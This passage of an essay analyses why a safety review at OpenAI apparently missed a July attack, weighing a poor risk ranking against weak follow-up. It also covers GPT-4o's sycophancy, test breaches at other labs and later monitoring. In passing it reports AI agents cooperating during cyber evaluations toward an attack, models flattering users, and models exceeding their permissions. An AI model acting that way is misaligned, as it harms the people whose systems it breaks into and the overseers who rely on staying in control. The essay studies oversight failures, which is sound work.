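The argument that OpenAI's ranking failed in July relies largely on the company's own statements. OpenAI monitored the work it considered highest-risk, but the attack came from other work. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI now considers its original framework obsolete for models that can hack on their own. On this view, a better ranking would have put cyber evaluations first, because they combined very capable models with reduced safeguards and a task that rewarded breaking into systems.

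The record more strongly supports the other reading, that the follow-up failed. The signs of late May, 27 June and 5 July all reached people at OpenAI despite the poor ranking. A better ranking would have produced more alerts, but they would have gone into a process that had already let a confirmed problem continue. If the responders had stopped the evaluation in June and asked why the agents were cooperating, OpenAI could probably have prevented the attack without changing its ranking. The ranking is still partly to blame, because people who believe work is low-risk are more likely to dismiss a warning about it.

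The evidence on GPT-4o points to a failure of prioritisation. Reviewers examined the model at the right stage, some noticed that something was wrong, and managers considered their concern before launch. But they had no test that could confirm it, because OpenAI had ranked sycophancy too low to build one. The breaches at Anthropic and AISI look more like failures of coverage, because the faults lay in how people had set up the tests. Too little is public about Meta's case to tell which kind of failure it was.

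The successes are mixed evidence for ranked review. OpenAI had put cybersecurity on its list and set a Critical threshold for it long before Astra existed, so the cybersecurity finding is an example of a ranked list directing attention to a danger in advance. The September alert came from monitoring that OpenAI had expanded because of the July attack. The tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra also came after July, when OpenAI had prioritised training models to stay within their permissions. In these last two cases, the risk had moved up the list after it had harmed another company.
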